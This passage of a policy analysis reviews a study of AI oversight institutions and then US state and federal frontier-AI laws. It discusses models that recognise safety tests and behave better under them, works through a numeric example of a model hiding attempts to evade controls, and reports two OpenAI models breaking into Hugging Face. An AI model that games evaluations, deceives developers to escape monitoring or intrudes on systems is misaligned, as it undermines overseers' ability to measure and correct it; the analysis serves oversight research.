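The difference is greatest on accountability. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, and can withdraw a product. Its advisers and Congress also hold public hearings. Frontier companies choose what to disclose and do not have to defend their safety decisions to anyone who could punish them. METR's later reviews of Anthropic supplied some of the missing information, but METR can't impose consequences. Under the study's scoring rules, one missing condition is enough for a score of "failing".

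Two of Rost's corrigibility ratings look inconsistent. Britain's institute is rated "failing" because it cannot make a company change or withhold a model, while the companies' own commitments are rated only "strained" because a company can at least correct itself. But no outside authority can act under those commitments either, and Rost concedes that another reviewer might call them "failing" too.

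Rost devised the framework and was the only rater, so the ratings depend on one person's judgment. Rost lists three further ratings that could reasonably go the other way and suggests that independent analysts repeat the exercise. Publishing the questions and evidence behind every rating makes that possible, though it does not show how far other raters would agree.

A deeper problem is that, with only six cases, the effect of a system's capability is hard to separate from the effect of a weak institution. The arrangements for the most capable systems did worst, but they were also the newest and weakest. The FDA has regulated since 1906 and the voluntary commitments date from 2023, so ranking the cases by the institution's age would fit about as well. Leaving out the nuclear comparison, the number of strained or failing ratings rises from one for the FDA to three for the AI Act, four for Britain's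 institute and six for voluntary commitments. The courts' software also has three, although it predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. Weak oversight evidently produces strain even with a simple tool, which favours the institutional explanation. Strong oversight of very capable models would be a better test, and Europe began to provide one in August 2026, after the study appeared.

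### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Rost argues that disclosure, the usual remedy for weak oversight, is less effective when a model can recognise a test. Disclosure would work for the courts' software, whose maker treats the method as a trade secret. A statistician who saw the method could assess it, because the program behaves the same whether or not someone is examining it. But according to research that Rost cites, some frontier models recognise safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80% and adjust their answers.

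Suppose a model tries to get around its controls in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves at its usual 5% rate in the rest. Testers who run 1,000 tests would therefore expect to see 10 attempts instead of 50. If the company's limit is 2%, the model passes with a measured rate of 1%. Even if the company published accurate records of every test, readers would underestimate the real rate by a factor of five.

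Making the tests compulsory would not correct that figure, so the problem affects regulators as much as companies. It also limits what AI governance can borrow from nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges, but a test can show that a model has an ability and cannot prove that it lacks one.

The argument applies most strongly to disclosure of test results. Records of ordinary work may reveal what a test missed, because a model is less likely to take that work for a test, though it might also behave carefully there if it treated all its work as monitored. Testers can also make their tests look more like ordinary work. The 80% figure does not measure how often models hide something, because a model can recognise a test without cheating on it. Still, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

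### The charge against voluntary codes

Critics commonly say that voluntary codes fail on long-term risk because companies can revoke them, assess their own compliance and yield to competitive pressure. The eight cases support these three claims to different degrees.

Google and Anthropic both withdrew important promises, so revocation is a weakness of self-governance. But the Asilomar principles have stood since 2017, and OpenAI never revoked its promise to help a rival that was close to building general AI. Neither text has visibly constrained anyone, because the principles are too vague to break and OpenAI decides whether the conditions of its promise are met. Governments also revoke policies. The first US policy on self-driving cars lasted a year, and President Biden's order on AI lasted 15 months. Parliaments generally act more slowly, and legislators have to vote in public.

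When companies grade themselves, it is hard to know whether they have kept their commitments. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report, for example, could not tell how close the company was to one of its thresholds. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House pledges and found that some publish little evidence of compliance. But companies do sometimes grade themselves unfavorably. OpenAI shelved a finished model after its own tests, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research.

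The part about competition has the most support, because the companies themselves cite it. Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its reason for no longer promising to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made allowances for what their rivals do. There are counterexamples too. Biologists kept to their moratorium in 1974, and Anthropic put off its next training run by at least six weeks in 2026. But the biologists worked in a small field with little commercial pressure, and the AI companies' delays lasted only weeks. No leading AI company has yet permanently abandoned a model because it could not make the model safe.

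The charge also leaves out what the voluntary texts achieved. Companies were writing thresholds for dangerous abilities before any law required them to. Their codes have done more to identify long-term risk than to make anyone act on it when action is expensive.

Rost proposes keeping the useful part through a plan modelled on the FDA's change plans. A frontier company would agree on thresholds and tests with a regulator, and going beyond them would trigger an outside review. Existing safety frameworks are similar, except that the companies enforce them themselves. A model that games its tests would defeat this arrangement too.

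### The charge against sector rules

The matching complaint about sector rules is that they fail to address long-term risk because they apply to particular uses of AI and respond to harms that are already known. The point about uses is largely right. The road safety agency can act only when a vehicle is involved, and the FDA only when a product has a medical purpose, so neither can act when a general-purpose model deceives its developers during training.

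The second half, that governments act only after harm, is much weaker. The FDA reviews many devices before anyone can be hurt by them, and Britain's law on automated vehicles requires authorisation before a car may drive itself. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA required containment for experiments whose dangers were still hypothetical. Road safety comes closest to fitting the claim, since US officials began work on a binding driving standard only after a run of incidents, but they already had broad powers over unforeseen defects.

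It is also harsh to say that an agency failed at a job it was never given. The mistake was US advisers' assumption in 2016 that agencies overseeing particular uses of AI would be enough until general AI was close. Europe dropped a similar assumption when it added duties for general-purpose models to a law that originally regulated AI by its use.

A regulator can also oversee a company as a whole, whatever it makes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this for the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, and points out that American regulators already do it in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. It warns that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may soon be out of date. Recent state laws combine both approaches, since they regulate developers but use computing power to define which developers are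 covered.

### From company frameworks to state law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American law to set enforceable rules for frontier models. It drew on policy advice and on the companies' own frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles for lawmakers without supporting or opposing any bill, and lawmakers called those principles sound in SB 53. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they also noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an "industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

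Lawmakers acted without a disaster to prompt them. Four months earlier, a background paper for legislators, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), had described the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. The lawmakers' decision to act counts against the idea that regulation must wait for known harms.

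Much of what SB 53 requires already appears in companies' own frameworks. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. It must also cover risks from models that only its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Anthropic endorsed the final bill and noted that its requirements largely matched what the company already did.

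The new parts concern what happens after publication:

- The company must follow its own framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It normally sends the office a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months.
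- It may not punish staff in safety roles for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.
- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

So companies can now be fined for breaking their promises, but the fines are low. For a company only just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% of turnover in Europe. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks could also encourage vague promises. A company that promises to test every model for 60 days can be fined for stopping at 40, while one that promises "appropriate" testing is much less likely to be fined. The state can limit this by requiring detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the required level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

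SB 53 also leaves promises easy to withdraw. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and nobody has to approve the change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A broader category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. This partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests, because it covers their behaviour outside those tests. But when two OpenAI models broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law may not have required a report, since nobody appears to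 have been hurt. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to deal with AI that automates its own development.

The most urgent gap may be in the definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer. The company is still covered if it has trained any model above the threshold, but it only has to publish a report with a new model if that model exceeds the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment had warned about definitions becoming outdated in this way. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to change them.

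New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law than it does now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul complained the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version of March 2026 closely tracks California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

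New York is stricter in one clear respect, giving companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state also gives rule-making power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers as companies, so it has experience with the approach the Carnegie Endowment recommends. The new office could fix some gaps by making rules, without waiting for a new law.

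Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. The wait until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, but the voluntary audits under the White House accord will come first and may shape what people expect an audit to include.

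Some people who usually distrust regulation support these laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. None of the three states, however, has created an agency whose approval developers need before releasing a frontier model.

### Three bills in Congress

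A federal regulator could have that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

| Bill | Who tests models | Main difference from the others |
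|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model may be released without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on the pace of development; liability for what models do |

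All three bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place. The original version, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. As of December, Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version.

What a law covers depends heavily on its definitions, as an earlier federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act shows. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an event could count as a critical safety incident under the draft without causing actual harm, which would have closed a gap in the state laws. But the draft's definition created a new gap by leaving out models that deceive their developers to escape controls or monitoring.

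Companies are trying to influence federal law too. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Company ideas can also make a law stronger. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every developer. Amodei's November proposals included such monitors, as well as speed limits on AI that improves itself.

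The SAFE AI Act includes versions of both. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would test models before release and before companies used them internally, a stage that review before sale does not cover. The regulator could require limits on how fast capabilities grow and a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

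The draft bill comes closest to solving the collective action problem, because its limits could apply to all the leading American developers at once. It would not bind foreign developers, and evaluators inside a company would still face models that recognise tests. It is also the only one of the three approaches with formal support from both parties, though Maloy is its sole Republican sponsor. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.
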